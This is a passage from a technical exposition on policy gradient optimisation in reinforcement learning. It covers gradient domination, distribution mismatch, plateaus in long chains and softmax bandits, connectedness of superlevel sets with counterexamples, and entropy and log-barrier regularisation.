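Its derivative with respect to θ₂ is (1 + θ₁)/2, which is at least 1/2 everywhere, so a stationary point must have θ₂ = 1. The derivative with respect to θ₁ is then 1/2, so θ₁ must also be 1. The only stationary point left is (1, 1), which is also the optimum of the original return. Starting from (0, 0), gradient ascent first raises θ₂, which makes the slope in θ₁ positive.

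The lemma is exact at (0, 0). The optimal policy visits each state once per run, and the current policy visits each state in half of the runs, so the ratio is 2. G is 1/2, so the bound is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the true gap. If only a small fraction m of the runs started in the second state, the ratio would be 1/m, and the objective would be almost flat near (0, 0).

With poor coverage, the landscape can even have a suboptimal local maximum in the full policy class. Bhandari and Russo describe a row of states in which the agent always starts at the left end. Each step costs 1 at the left end, 2 in the states between and nothing at the right end, so over a long enough horizon the agent does best to go all the way right. Suppose the policy always goes left. Adding a small probability of going right in the first state raises the cost immediately, and it lowers the total cost only if the agent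 also keeps going right in the later states. The current policy sends the agent back left from those states, so no small change to the policy lowers the total cost.

The size of D depends on μ. As Xiao (2022) notes in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*, D is finite if and only if runs can start in every state that the optimal policy visits. If μ is uniform, D is at most the number of states. D is 1 if we both start runs and evaluate policies from the long-run distribution of an optimal policy, but a designer who knew that distribution would have little need to train. Older analyses of approximate dynamic programming use similar ratios that cover every policy, not just an optimal one. Requiring those ratios to be finite restricts the environment, whereas a suitable μ makes D finite in any finite environment.

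### Weak and strong domination

Optimisation theory has a better-known condition of this type. The *Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition* bounds the gap by a multiple of the *squared* size of the gradient:

J* − J(θ) ≤ C · ‖∇J(θ)‖².

The lemma of Agarwal and colleagues bounds the gap by the first power of the gradient, which is weaker than the squared bound close to the optimum. If the gap is 0.01 and C is 1, the gradient must be at least 0.1 under the squared bound but only 0.01 under the first-power bound. Bhandari and Russo call the squared and first-power bounds gradient dominance of degree two and degree one, respectively. Every stationary point is optimal under either bound.

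The two conditions guarantee different speeds of convergence. Suppose the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, a property called *smoothness*. A step of size 1/L then raises the return by at least g²/(2L), where g is the size of the gradient or, if there are constraints, the length of the step divided by the step size. Under the squared condition, g² is at least the gap divided by C, so each step closes at least a fixed fraction of the gap, which therefore shrinks geometrically. Under the first-power condition, the guaranteed gain is proportional to the square of the gap. Halving a gap of 0.01 can then take ten times as many steps as halving a gap of 0.1, and after k steps the gap is at most of order 1/k.

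Bhandari and Russo show that adding a suitable penalty to the cost of each step turns the weak condition into the strong one. The penalty grows without limit as the probability of any action approaches zero. Gradient methods then converge geometrically, but to the optimum of the penalised problem, where the policy always keeps some randomness.

### Projected gradient ascent

The simplest algorithm to which the lemma applies is *projected gradient ascent* on the action probabilities. Each iteration takes a step of size η along ∇J_μ and then replaces the result, separately in each state, with the nearest valid probability distribution. Write |S| and |A| for the numbers of states and actions. With exact gradients, rewards between 0 and 1 and η = (1−γ)³/(2γ|A|), Agarwal and colleagues prove that the best policy among the first T iterations is within ε of the optimal return if

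T > 64 · γ · |S| · |A| · D² / ((1−γ)⁶ · ε²).

Each factor comes from a step of the proof. The smoothness constant is L = 2γ|A|/(1−γ)³, which contributes |A| and three powers of 1/(1−γ). The initial gap can be as large as 1/(1−γ), which adds a fourth power. The total gain over T steps cannot exceed the initial gap, so at least one step has a gradient no larger than √(2L·gap/T). The lemma then bounds the distance from the optimum in terms of this gradient. Its factor D/(1−γ) enters squared, and |S| comes from the largest possible distance between two policies.

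This argument uses the lemma only once, at the step with the smallest gradient. Xiao uses it at every step, as in the calculation for weak domination above, and obtains for μ = ρ

J(π*) − J(π_k) ≤ 128 · |S| · |A| · D² / (k · (1−γ)⁵),

where π_k is the policy after k steps. The required number of steps now grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε². *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, a 2025 paper, carries the same argument over to problems without discounting.

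Xiao describes the constants in earlier bounds of this kind as very large, and the two-state problem shows how loose the bounds can be. After rescaling the costs to rewards between 0 and 1, we have |S| = |A| = 2, γ = 0.8 and D = 2.2. For an accuracy of 0.01, the first theorem gives a bound of about 155 billion steps and Xiao's gives about 770 million. Started from "always left" with the prescribed step size of 0.0025, the algorithm reaches the exact optimal policy after about 3,200 steps. For the first 1,300 or so, it changes the policy only in the right state, and it starts to change the left state once crossing over becomes worthwhile. This is the safe order of changes from the previous section, and the algorithm follows it using only the gradient, without being given the better policy.

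The small step size accounts for most of those 3,200 steps. *On the Convergence of Projected Policy Gradient for Any Constant Step Sizes* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves that the method reaches an optimal policy after finitely many iterations for every constant step size. As the step size grows, the method turns into *policy iteration*, which computes Q for the current policy and then switches every state to its best action. Policy iteration solves the two-state problem in two rounds. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) shows that, for any constant step size, the gap shrinks geometrically until the method terminates. The lemma guarantees only the weak form of domination, but the algorithm often converges much faster than that form alone would imply.

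### A long chain with one distant reward

The dependence on D is different, because some problems really are that slow. Agarwal and colleagues consider a row of H+2 states, numbered from 0 to H+1. Every run starts in state 0, which leads to state 1. In states 1 to H the agent has four actions, one that moves it a state to the right and three that move it a state to the left. The last state gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and no other state gives any reward. The discount factor is H/(H+1), so rewards about H steps away still matter.

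Agarwal and colleagues prove that if a policy gives every action a positive probability but chooses the right one with probability below 1/4 in each state, the gradient of its return has size at most (1/3)^(H/4). The same bound holds for all higher derivatives up to order H/(40·log 2H) − 1. Yet the policy's return falls short of the optimum by at least (H+1)/8 − (H+1)²/3^H.

For H = 1,000, the first and second derivatives are below 10⁻¹¹⁸. The policy's return is practically zero, while the best return is about 368. The usual 32-bit number format would round such a gradient to zero. Choosing the initial probabilities carefully does not avoid this region, because for any fixed choice, some relabelling of the four actions gives the right one the smallest probability in every state, which is at most 1/4.

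The gradient is small everywhere in the chain. The derivative with respect to the probability of going right in state i is the expected discounted number of visits to i times the difference in value between its two neighbours. The agent moves left at least three times as often as right, so each additional state between the start and i cuts the visits by a factor of roughly three, and each additional state between i and the reward cuts the value by a similar factor. The product therefore contains about H such factors wherever i is.

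This also explains why methods for escaping saddle points don't help. They leave a saddle by following upward curvature, which they find from second derivatives or by adding random noise that the curvature amplifies. They would work in the two-decision chain, where the return curves upward from (0, 0) along the diagonal. In the long chain, each further derivative removes at most two of the H small factors, so the curvature is also exponentially small, as are many of the higher derivatives. The region is therefore a plateau, with the return almost constant near any point on it.

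None of this contradicts the gradient domination lemma. All runs start in state 0, so D is infinite, and even the sharper ratio d*(s)/d(s) is at least of order 4^H. The lemma multiplies the tiny gradient by one of these factors, so its bound on the gap is too large to be useful.

Agarwal and colleagues point to two algorithms that solve the chain with an amount of experience that grows only polynomially with H: E³, by Kearns and Singh, and R-MAX, by Brafman and Tennenholtz. R-MAX builds a model of the environment, assumes that any action it has not tried often enough leads to the highest possible reward, and plans a route to such actions. In the chain, it learns which action leads right from state 1, uses it to reach state 2, experiments there, and continues to the end. It does not need the current policy to have a useful gradient. The chain is therefore not a hard problem in itself, and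 the result is a limit on methods that look for a policy with a small gradient.

Gradient-like methods also do well on the chain if they know the exact value of every action in every state. Xiao analyses *projected Q-descent*, which drops the weight d(s) from the update, so the updates don't shrink in states the policy rarely visits. It takes on the order of 1/((1−γ)²·ε) iterations, regardless of D or the number of states, and the natural policy gradient has the same guarantee. But an agent that has to estimate Q from its own runs has no data about states it never reaches. Agarwal and colleagues note that every method they study suffers from poor exploration to some degree when it works from samples.

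### Choosing where training runs start

A designer who can choose the starting state can avoid the problem. If training runs in the long chain start in a uniformly random state, D is at most H+2. The theorem of Agarwal and colleagues then guarantees success in roughly 256·H⁹/ε² steps, a very loose but polynomial bound. Some runs now start next to the reward, where the agent quickly learns to go right. This raises the value of the preceding state.

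A distribution μ chosen for this purpose is called an *exploratory* start or *restart distribution*. In the full policy class, some policy is optimal from every state, so if μ gives every state a positive probability, any policy that maximises J_μ also maximises J_ρ. In a restricted class, the best policy for μ may differ from the best one for ρ.

A simulator usually provides a restart distribution, since a program that simulates a game, a warehouse or a robot arm can start a run in any state it can represent. Bhandari and Russo assume such a simulator throughout. They also note that many applied papers rely on diverse starting states without drawing attention to it, some through explicit restarts and others through continual training that gradually widens the range of states the agent meets. Starting states are harder to control without a simulator, because a physical robot has to be placed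 in each one and a firm that experiments with prices on real customers cannot choose their histories.

Even with a simulator, picking a good μ can be difficult. In a problem with billions of states, a uniform μ starts nearly all runs in states that no sensible policy would enter, and D may be in the billions. Starting from states that a skilled human passed through would give a much smaller D, provided the human's route resembles an optimal policy's.

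Sometimes the structure of the problem provides a good starting distribution. In the *optimal stopping* problem of Bhandari and Russo, an agent receives a sequence of random offers and decides when to accept one. The agent's decisions do not affect the market conditions that determine the offers. Simulating the market with an agent that never accepts gives a starting distribution for which the factor corresponding to D in their analysis is at most 1.

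Being free to choose the starting state helps less when the objective is the average reward over an endless run. The bound d(s) ≥ (1−γ)·μ(s) comes from the first step of each run, which has no weight in the long-run average. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) therefore has to bound the mismatch for the policies the algorithm passes through, and identifies this as a central technical difficulty of the average-reward setting.

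## Why neither property implies the other

In a discounted problem with the full policy class and training runs that can start in any state, the return has connected superlevel sets and no suboptimal stationary points. Zeng and colleagues argue that neither property implies the other in general, and give a function as a counterexample to each implication.

With a single parameter, the absence of suboptimal stationary points does imply connectedness. If the superlevel set at level λ is disconnected, it contains two points a and b with a point between them where the return is below λ. The lowest return on the interval from a to b therefore occurs strictly between them, at a point where the slope is zero. The return there is below λ, so this is a suboptimal stationary point. The converse fails even with a single parameter. If the return is x³ on the interval from −1 to 1, every superlevel set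 is an interval, but there is a stationary point at 0, where the return is 0 and the best return is 1.

The argument fails with two parameters. At the lowest point of a path between two peaks, the slope along the path is zero, but the ground may still slope sideways. Shifting the path uphill then raises its lowest point. The ground there is level in every direction only when no such shift helps, as at a mountain pass. A function can therefore have two separate peaks and no other stationary point only if every path between them can be replaced by one with a higher lowest point.

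### Two peaks without a pass

The example of Zeng and colleagues lives on the box with x between −4 and 4 and y between −2 and 0. For x ≥ 0 it is

f(x, y) = −(x−1)³ + 3(x−1) − y² − 2y − 0.02·(y+10)²·(10−x²),

and the left half mirrors the right. The gradient is zero at exactly two points, about (3.05, −1.12) and (−3.05, −1.12). Both are global maxima, with a value of about −2.58. Any path between them crosses the line x = 0, where f is never above −14.8, so at every level between −14.8 and −2.58 the superlevel set falls into two pieces.

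However, the example fails because of the edge of the box. At (0, −2) the gradient is (0, −1.2), which points straight out of the box, so no feasible move gives a first-order gain. This makes (0, −2) a third stationary point, with a value of −14.8, under the definition for constrained problems that the gradient domination lemma uses. On the whole plane, the same formula has an ordinary saddle point at (0, −2.5), just below the box.

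A polynomial that Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock (2026) give in *Smooth, globally Polyak–Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares* has no such defect. Written as a return, it is

J(x, y) = −(x²y − x − 1)² − (x² − 1)²

on the whole plane. The slope in y is −2x²·(x²y − x − 1), which is zero only if x = 0 or the bracket is zero. On the line x = 0 the slope in x is −2, so no point there is stationary. Where the bracket is zero, the slope in x is −4x(x² − 1), which leaves x = 1 and x = −1. The only stationary points are therefore (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and both have the best possible return, 0. Yet J is −2 everywhere on the line x = 0, which separates them, so the superlevel sets at all levels above −2 are disconnected.

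The pass is missing because no crossing between the peaks is the highest. A ridge runs from each peak towards larger y, and the two ridges approach each other. The bottom of the dip between them is at about −2.05 at y = 10 and −2.005 at y = 100, and it keeps rising without ever reaching −2.

The gradient also shrinks towards zero along these ever better crossings while the gap to the optimum stays near 2. The polynomial therefore has no suboptimal stationary points, but no constant multiple of the gradient bounds its gap. Would such a bound restore connectedness? Not at the top level. Thoma, Shen and He (2026), in *On the Connectedness of Sublevel Sets in Invex Optimization*, use the function (y²−1)²/(1+e^(−x)) as a cost. Replacing the S-shaped factor with e^x and changing the sign gives

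J(x, y) = −e^x · (y² − 1)².

The partial derivative of J with respect to x equals J, so the norm of the gradient is everywhere at least the gap to the best return, 0. J therefore satisfies gradient domination with constant 1 on the whole plane, but its superlevel set at level 0 is disconnected, because the optimal points form two separate lines, y = 1 and y = −1. The superlevel set at any level below 0 is connected, because J is above that level between the lines when x is sufficiently negative.

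### When the implication does hold

Both plane examples depend on crossings that keep improving towards infinity. Thoma and colleagues rule this out by requiring that every point have a bounded region outside which the return is lower than at that point. They prove that, under this condition, all superlevel sets are connected if every stationary point is optimal. The proof uses Guy Katriel's 1994 mountain pass theorem. Softmax policies do not meet the condition, because adding the same number, however large, to all scores in a state leaves the policy, and therefore the return, unchanged.

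The squared form of gradient domination can guarantee connected superlevel sets without this requirement. Boumal and colleagues prove that if an infinitely differentiable function on the whole space satisfies the squared bound with the same constant everywhere, its set of optima is connected and a change of coordinates turns the optimality gap into a sum of squares. All its superlevel sets are therefore also connected.

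The direct parameterisation differs in that its set of policies is convex, bounded and includes its boundary. *Regularity Conditions for Critical Point Convergence* (Maullin-Sapey and Davenport, 2025) states a mountain pass theorem for such sets. Suppose that on every path between two points, the function falls at least a fixed amount below its value at the lower point. Then there is a third point, lower than both, from which no permitted direction improves the function to first order. This point may lie on the boundary, as (0, −2) does in the box.

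For policies, this implies that the superlevel sets of the return are connected. Suppose training runs can start in every state, so that the gradient domination lemma excludes suboptimal stationary points, and take two policies with return at least λ, where λ is below the best return. By the theorem, we can choose a path between them whose return falls below λ by as little as we like. No policy with return near λ is stationary, so moving every policy on the path slightly uphill raises the whole path to λ or above. The optimal policies are those that choose only optimal actions in each state, and they form a convex set, which is also connected.

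Zeng and colleagues conclude from their box function that connectedness in reinforcement learning cannot be derived from gradient domination. That conclusion is too strong for the direct parameterisation with full coverage. Their construction with occupancy measures still gives more than such a derivation would, since its path is explicit and the same for every reward, and Müller and Montúfar's version does not need full coverage.

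### The volcano

For the opposite direction Zeng and colleagues use

g(x, y) = −(x² + y²)² + 4(x² + y²),

a surface shaped like a volcano. Its height depends only on r² = x² + y². The rim is the circle r² = 2, where g = 4, and the bottom of the crater is the origin, where g = 0. For a level λ between 0 and 4, the superlevel set is the ring of points with r² between 2 − √(4−λ) and 2 + √(4−λ). For λ ≤ 0 it is a full disc. All these sets are connected, but the gradient at the origin is zero, so the origin is a suboptimal stationary point.

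This stationary point hinders gradient ascent little, because it is a local minimum and a run stays there only if it starts exactly there. Near the origin the gradient is about 8r and points outwards, so a step of size 0.01 multiplies the distance from the origin by about 1.08. A run that starts at a distance of one millionth reaches a distance of about one tenth after 150 steps.

In reinforcement learning, the return θ₁·θ₂ of the chain of two decisions has connected superlevel sets and a suboptimal stationary point at (0, 0). Here too, gradient ascent escapes the stationary point from any nearby starting point where the probability of going right is positive in at least one state.

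### What connectedness rules out

If every superlevel set is connected, there can be no strict suboptimal local maximum, meaning a point whose return is higher than that of all its close neighbours but lower than the best. Suppose θ₀ were such a point, with return λ₀. Every other point in some small ball around θ₀ has return below λ₀, so θ₀ is an isolated point of the superlevel set at level λ₀. The set also contains an optimal point, which lies outside the ball. Any path from θ₀ to the optimum must leave the set as it crosses the ball, so the set is disconnected.

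Freeman and Bruna (2016) use this argument in *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization*, which studies the training loss of neural networks. The argument fails if θ₀ has neighbours with exactly the same return. *Is the Skip Connection Provable to Reform the Neural Network Loss Landscape?* (2020) gives an example of a loss with connected sublevel sets and bad local minima of this flat kind.

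Connectedness still guarantees that a path of constant return leads from any suboptimal flat local maximum to a point where improvement is possible. If θ₀ is such a maximum, with return λ₀, then some path joins it to an optimum without the return ever falling below λ₀. The return stays at exactly λ₀ along the first stretch of this path, and there are higher points arbitrarily close to where that stretch ends.

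### A local maximum that traps gradient ascent

A small change to the two-decision chain produces such a flat local maximum. Suppose going right in the first state costs 1/4. The return becomes

J(θ₁, θ₂) = θ₁ · (θ₂ − 1/4),

and the best return is 3/4, at (1, 1). All superlevel sets are connected, because from any policy one can raise θ₂ to 1 without lowering the return, and all policies with θ₂ = 1 lie on a line along which the return rises steadily.

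The policies with θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ below 1/4 have return 0. Raising θ₁ slightly makes the return negative, since the agent loses 1/4 for a chance of less than 1/4 at the reward. Changing θ₂ has no effect, because the agent never reaches the second state. Each of these policies is therefore a suboptimal local maximum. Raising θ₂ above 1/4 and then raising θ₁ would increase the return without ever lowering it, but the gradient with respect to θ₂ is zero at these policies.

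Gradient ascent reaches these policies from some starting points. The slope is θ₂ − 1/4 in θ₁ and θ₁ in θ₂, so with small steps the sum θ₁ + θ₂ changes at the rate (θ₁ + θ₂) − 1/4. If the sum starts below 1/4, it keeps falling, so θ₂ never reaches 1/4 and θ₁ declines to 0, where the ascent stops. For example, a run that starts at (0.1, 0.1) ends near (0, 0.14) with a return of 0. About 3% of all policies are starting points that lead to this outcome. In these runs, the agent stops making the first move before it has learned what to do after it. Starting some episodes in the second state prevents this.

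Freeman and Bruna name a stronger property that would exclude such traps, namely that every point has a path to the optimum along which the function strictly improves. The function strictly improves along Müller and Montúfar's path in some problems, but from the chain's trapped policies the path has to begin with a section where the function is constant.

A similar situation arises in *linear quadratic Gaussian* control, where a controller acts on noisy measurements of a linear system and incurs a quadratic cost. *Connectivity of the Feasible and Sublevel Sets of Dynamic Output Feedback Control* (2022) proves that the strict sublevel sets of this cost have at most two connected pieces, although the cost has saddle points. *No Spurious Local Minima in Full-Order Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) shows how to escape a suboptimal stationary point. The controller there has redundant internal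 states. Replacing them with stable states that are disconnected from the rest leaves the controller's behaviour and cost unchanged, but for almost every choice of the new states, the cost then curves downward in some direction.

### Existence, search and speed

Connectedness concerns which paths exist, while gradient domination concerns the slope at an algorithm's current point. The table assumes that gradients are exact, steps are suitably small, the return is smooth and an optimum exists.

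| Property | Is there an improving path? | Does a gradient method find it? | How fast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected superlevel sets | A path leads to an optimum without dropping below the starting return, though it may include level stretches | Not always: the method can stop at a saddle point or a flat local maximum | No guarantee |
| No suboptimal stationary points | The gradient gives an improving direction at every suboptimal point | Yes, if the climb stays in a bounded region | No guarantee |
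| Gradient domination, first power | As above, with a minimum slope for each size of gap | Yes | Gap of order 1/k after k steps |
| Gradient domination, squared | As above, with a larger minimum slope near the optimum | Yes | Gap shrinks geometrically |

The speeds in the last two rows depend on the constant in the bound, which can be very large. In the long chain of Agarwal and colleagues, the return increases steadily along the occupancy path to the optimum, but the gradient at the start of the path is nearly zero.

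## Softmax policies: no bad stationary points, but very long plateaus

The gradient domination lemma concerns the gradient with respect to the action probabilities. The softmax parameterisation uses scores as parameters, which changes the shape of the optimisation landscape. This landscape also has no suboptimal stationary points, provided training runs can start in every state, but it has plateaus that can delay gradient ascent for an exponentially long time.

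### Where the softmax gradient vanishes

The softmax gradient given earlier, d(s)·π(a|s)·A(s, a)/(1−γ), follows from the way scores affect probabilities. Raising the score θ(s, a) makes action a more likely in state s and every other action less likely:

∂π(b|s)/∂θ(s, a) = π(b|s) · (1[a = b] − π(a|s)),

where 1[a = b] is 1 if a and b are the same action and 0 otherwise. In the policy gradient theorem, this leaves π(a|s) times the difference between Q(s, a) and the average of Q over the policy's actions. That average is V(s), so the difference is the advantage.

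If every state can be a starting state, d(s) is positive everywhere. Finite scores make every π(a|s) positive, so the gradient can be zero only if all advantages are zero. The performance difference lemma then implies that every policy has the same return, so the current one is optimal. If policies differ in return, there is therefore no stationary point at finite scores, and gradient ascent never stops.

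The surface does flatten towards infinity. As a policy approaches a deterministic one, the probabilities of all but one action in each state tend to zero. The advantage of the remaining action also tends to zero, because advantages average to zero under the policy. Every component of the gradient contains one of these factors. With |A| actions in each of |S| states there are |A|^|S| deterministic policies, and the gradient vanishes near all of them, including the worst. The direct parameterisation does not have this problem, because its gradient lacks the factor π(a|s) and still points towards increasing the probability of a better action that the policy never takes.

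### A bandit with two arms

A problem with a single decision is a *bandit*, named after slot machines, and its actions are *arms*. Let the arms pay 1 and 0, and let p be the probability of the good one. The return is p, the advantages are 1−p and −p, and the two components of the gradient are p(1−p) and −p(1−p). Under *gradient flow*, the limit of gradient ascent with very small steps, the difference x between the two scores grows at the rate 2p(1−p). Since p changes at p(1−p) times the rate of x,

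dp/dt = 2p²(1−p)².

One factor p(1−p) comes from the gradient. The other comes from softmax itself, which turns a change in score into only a small change in probability when p is near 0 or 1. Integrating gives the time needed to get from p₀ to 1/2:

t = ½ · [1/p₀ − 1/(1−p₀)] + ln((1−p₀)/p₀).

This is about 54 time units for p₀ = 0.01 and about 5,000 for p₀ = 0.0001. The score differences at these starting points are only −4.6 and −9.2, so the waiting time grows exponentially with the score deficit. Under the direct parameterisation, p rises at the constant rate 1/2 along the same flow, so it reaches 1/2 in less than one time unit from any starting point.

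The end of the climb is as slow as the start, because swapping p and 1−p leaves the equation unchanged. Going from p = 1/2 to p = 0.99 takes 54 time units, and going from 1/2 to 0.9999 takes 5,000. After a long time t, the gap to the best return is about 1/(2t).

### How a third arm delays the best one

With two arms, the good arm's probability always rises, but with three it can fall for a while. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) show this in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* for rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. If the arms start with probabilities 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, gradient ascent gets close to the optimal policy within 100 steps. If the first two probabilities are swapped, it takes more than 7,000 steps to get away from the second-best arm. After the swap, the second arm's score initially rises faster than the best arm's, at a rate of 0.05 · 0.75 ≈ 0.038 compared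 with 0.01 · 0.85 ≈ 0.009.

Once the second arm dominates, the worst arm helps to keep it there. The second arm's advantage is exactly

0.8 · π₃ − 0.1 · π₁,

which is positive as long as the worst arm is more than an eighth as likely as the best. The second arm's score then rises at nearly the full rate of its advantage, because its probability is close to 1, while the best arm's score rises at a rate that contains the tiny factor π₁. Near this corner the best arm gains on the second only if it is at least four times as likely as the worst. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call the effect self-trapping: arms worse than the favourite lower the average reward and so give the favourite a positive advantage.

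Gradient ascent always escapes the second arm eventually. Suppose the second arm's probability tended to 1. The best arm's advantage is always positive, so its score only rises, and its probability could vanish only if the second arm's score tended to infinity. The components of the gradient add up to zero, so the sum of the scores never changes, and the worst arm's score would have to tend to minus infinity. The best arm would then eventually stay more than eight times as likely as the worst. This would make the second arm's advantage negative, so its score would fall, which contradicts its tending to infinity.

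Agarwal and colleagues prove the general result that the value of every state converges to its optimum if every state can be a starting state and gradient ascent uses exact gradients and a step size of at most (1−γ)³/8. Their proof also assumes that some better action's probability tends to zero and derives a contradiction from how the scores would have to diverge. Mei and colleagues show that this convergence can fail if some states cannot be starting states.

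The theorem gives no rate. Agarwal and colleagues conjectured that convergence can be exponentially slow in quantities such as the number of states.

### An inequality with a shrinking constant

In a bandit, the gradient component that belongs to the best arm a* is π(a*) times the gap to the best return. The size of a vector is at least the size of any one component, so

‖∇J(θ)‖ ≥ π(a*) · (J* − J(θ)).

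Mei and colleagues call this a *non-uniform Łojasiewicz inequality*. It resembles gradient domination, but its factor depends on the current policy. No positive constant can replace this factor, since in the two-armed bandit the gradient has size √2·p(1−p) and the gap is 1−p, so their ratio is √2·p, which goes to 0 as p does.

For problems with many states, write a*(s) for the action that an optimal policy takes in state s. Mei and colleagues prove that

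‖∇J_μ(θ)‖ ≥ minₛ π(a*(s)|s) / ( √|S| · maxₛ [d*(s)/d(s)] ) · (J_ρ(π*) − J_ρ(π)).

The performance difference lemma expresses the gap as a sum over states of d*(s)·A(s, a*(s))/(1−γ). Each term is a gradient component multiplied by d*(s)/d(s) and divided by π(a*(s)|s). The inequality follows from taking the worst case of both factors over states and bounding the sum of gradient components by √|S| times the gradient norm. The coverage ratio d*(s)/d(s) also appears in the gradient domination lemma, while the division by π(a*(s)|s) comes from the softmax parametrisation.

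Let c be the smallest probability that the policy gives to an optimal action in any state at any time during training. Mei and colleagues show that the gap after t steps is at most C/(c²·t), where C is polynomial in the number of states, in 1/(1−γ) and in measures of how well the starting distribution covers the states. The convergence theorem of Agarwal and colleagues implies that c is positive but does not show how small it can be. In a bandit with K arms and a uniform initial policy, c is at least 1/K, and the gap is at most 5K²/t.

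The dependence on t cannot be improved. Mei and colleagues prove that in every problem the gap is eventually at least (1−γ)⁵·Δ²/(12t), where Δ is the smallest difference in value, over all states, between the optimal action and any other.

### A chain that takes exponentially long

With many states, a uniform initial policy no longer keeps c large. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, prove this for every discount factor above 0.96 and every sufficiently large number of states |S|. They construct a problem on which gradient ascent with step size η needs at least

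(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

steps to bring the gap, averaged over all states, down to 0.07. Here c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and no state has more than three actions.

The algorithm otherwise runs under favourable conditions. It has exact gradients and starts from a uniform policy, and its training runs start in uniformly random states, so the distribution mismatch coefficient is at most |S|. For projected gradient ascent on the same problem, the theorem of Agarwal and colleagues gives a step count that grows only like |S|³. The difficulty therefore comes from the softmax scores, not from poor state coverage.

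The problem is a chain of key states whose length is proportional to 1/(1−γ). In key state s, from the third onwards, the agent has three options:

- *cash in*: collect a reward of about 1/2 and end the run;
- *pass on*: collect nothing and move to a connecting state, from which the agent can either end the run with about 1/2 or continue to state s−1;
- *gamble*: collect slightly less than for cashing in, then usually end the run but occasionally move to the connecting state for s−2.

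States 1 and 2 each have one good action, with a reward near 1, and one bad action, with a reward near −1. The optimal policy passes on until it reaches one of these states, and earns nearly 1 from every key state.

Passing on is better than cashing in only after the agent has learned what to do further down the chain. At first the agent chooses at random in states 1 and 2 and earns nothing there on average, so cashing in has the higher value and the score of passing on falls in all the other key states. States 1 and 2 exist in many copies, and the agent visits each copy so rarely that learning what to do there takes on the order of |S|/η steps.

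Suppose that state s−2 reaches a value of about 1/2 after t steps, where t is in units that absorb the factors of η and 1−γ. By then the score of passing on in state s has fallen to about −½·log t. The gamble now pays slightly more than cashing in. Passing on becomes the best option once state s−1 has improved as well, but by that time it is so rare that its score barely moves. Gambling gains score instead and cashing in loses it, until cashing in and passing on have roughly equal scores. The three scores always add up to zero, so the score of gambling is then about log t, and the probability of passing on is at most about

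exp(−½·log t − log t) = t^(−1.5).

As in the two-armed bandit, recovering from a small probability takes time proportional to the inverse of that probability, so state s needs on the order of t^1.5 steps. Without the gamble, the probability of passing on would fall only to about 1/t, and recovery would take time proportional to t.

If a state takes time t to converge, the state two places later therefore takes at least roughly t^1.5. For γ = 0.99, the construction allows up to 18 key states, and eight such steps raise this bound to about t^26. A longer horizon allows a longer chain, so the exponent itself grows exponentially in 1/(1−γ).

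The theorem is a worst-case result. It does not predict training times for problems of ordinary size, because the constants in its proof require more than 10⁴⁰ states. It also covers only constant step sizes below (1−γ)²/5. Li and colleagues suggest adaptive step sizes as one possible way around the bound.

### A bonus for randomness

The *entropy* of a policy in a state, −Σ π(a|s)·log π(a|s), measures how random its choice of action is. It is 0 for a deterministic policy and log|A| for a uniform one. *Entropy regularisation* adds τ times the discounted sum of these entropies to the return, where τ is called the *temperature*. The gradient is still d(s)·π(a|s)·A(s, a)/(1−γ), but the advantage now contains the term −τ·log π(a|s), which grows as the action becomes less likely.

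The optimal policy for the new objective is the softmax of Q/τ, where Q includes the future entropy bonuses. Its scores are finite, so the optimum is no longer at infinity. Mei and colleagues show that the size of the gradient is now at least a positive factor times the *square root* of the gap. This is the stronger, squared form of gradient domination, with a non-uniform constant. The factor depends on the smallest probability of any action, which stays above a positive bound during training because the new optimum gives every action some probability. The gap then shrinks geometrically, like e^(−Ct) for some constant C, instead of like 1/t.

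The entropy bonus helps mostly near the end of optimisation. With the bonus, the score difference x in the two-armed bandit changes at the rate 2p(1−p)·(1 − τx) and tends to 1/τ. The bonus helps little on the plateau because its gradient contains the same small factor p as the reward's gradient. At p = 0.0001 and τ = 0.1, x rises a little less than twice as fast as it would without the bonus.

A higher temperature gives faster convergence but moves the optimum further from the best policy. A low temperature makes C tiny, because the worst arm's probability at the optimum is then of order e^(−1/τ). Mei and colleagues suggest training a bandit policy first with entropy regularisation and then without it. Their bound for the first stage is of order e^(1/τ) steps, or about 22,000 for τ = 0.1, ignoring constants. Entropy is usually justified as a means of exploration, but they also present it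 as an aid to optimisation, because it speeds up convergence even when the gradients are exact.

Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026), in *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs*, extend the geometric rate to log-linear policies, including problems with continuous states and actions. They assume that the features can represent the Q-function of every policy, up to a term that depends only on the state. For each policy π there is then a parameter vector θ_π whose scores match Q/τ, and

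∇J(θ) = τ/(1−γ) · F(θ) · (θ_π − θ).

F(θ) is the *Fisher information matrix*, which measures how sensitive the policy's action probabilities are to the parameters. The gradient therefore pulls θ towards a moving target, but only weakly in directions that hardly affect the policy.

The proof has to show that F(θ) does not degenerate during training. As a policy concentrates on a single point in a continuous range of actions, its entropy penalty grows without bound. For suitable features, such as trigonometric functions, the penalty therefore grows without bound as the parameters do. Since the regularised return never falls during training, the parameters stay in a bounded region. With finitely many actions the penalty is bounded and this argument fails, so Mei and colleagues use a different proof. The argument also fails for some reasonable features, including the piecewise linear "hat" functions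 common in numerical analysis. The rate that Chen and colleagues obtain depends on the initial parameters.

### A barrier against rare actions

Agarwal and colleagues analyse a stronger penalty, the *log barrier*, which adds λ times the average of log π(a|s) over all states and actions. Entropy is never more than log|A|, so it can only change the objective by a limited amount, whereas the log barrier tends to minus infinity as any probability tends to zero. Its contribution to the gradient is

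(λ/|S|) · (1/|A| − π(a|s)),

which has no factor that vanishes for rare actions. If an action is almost extinct, its score still rises at a rate of about λ/(|S|·|A|).

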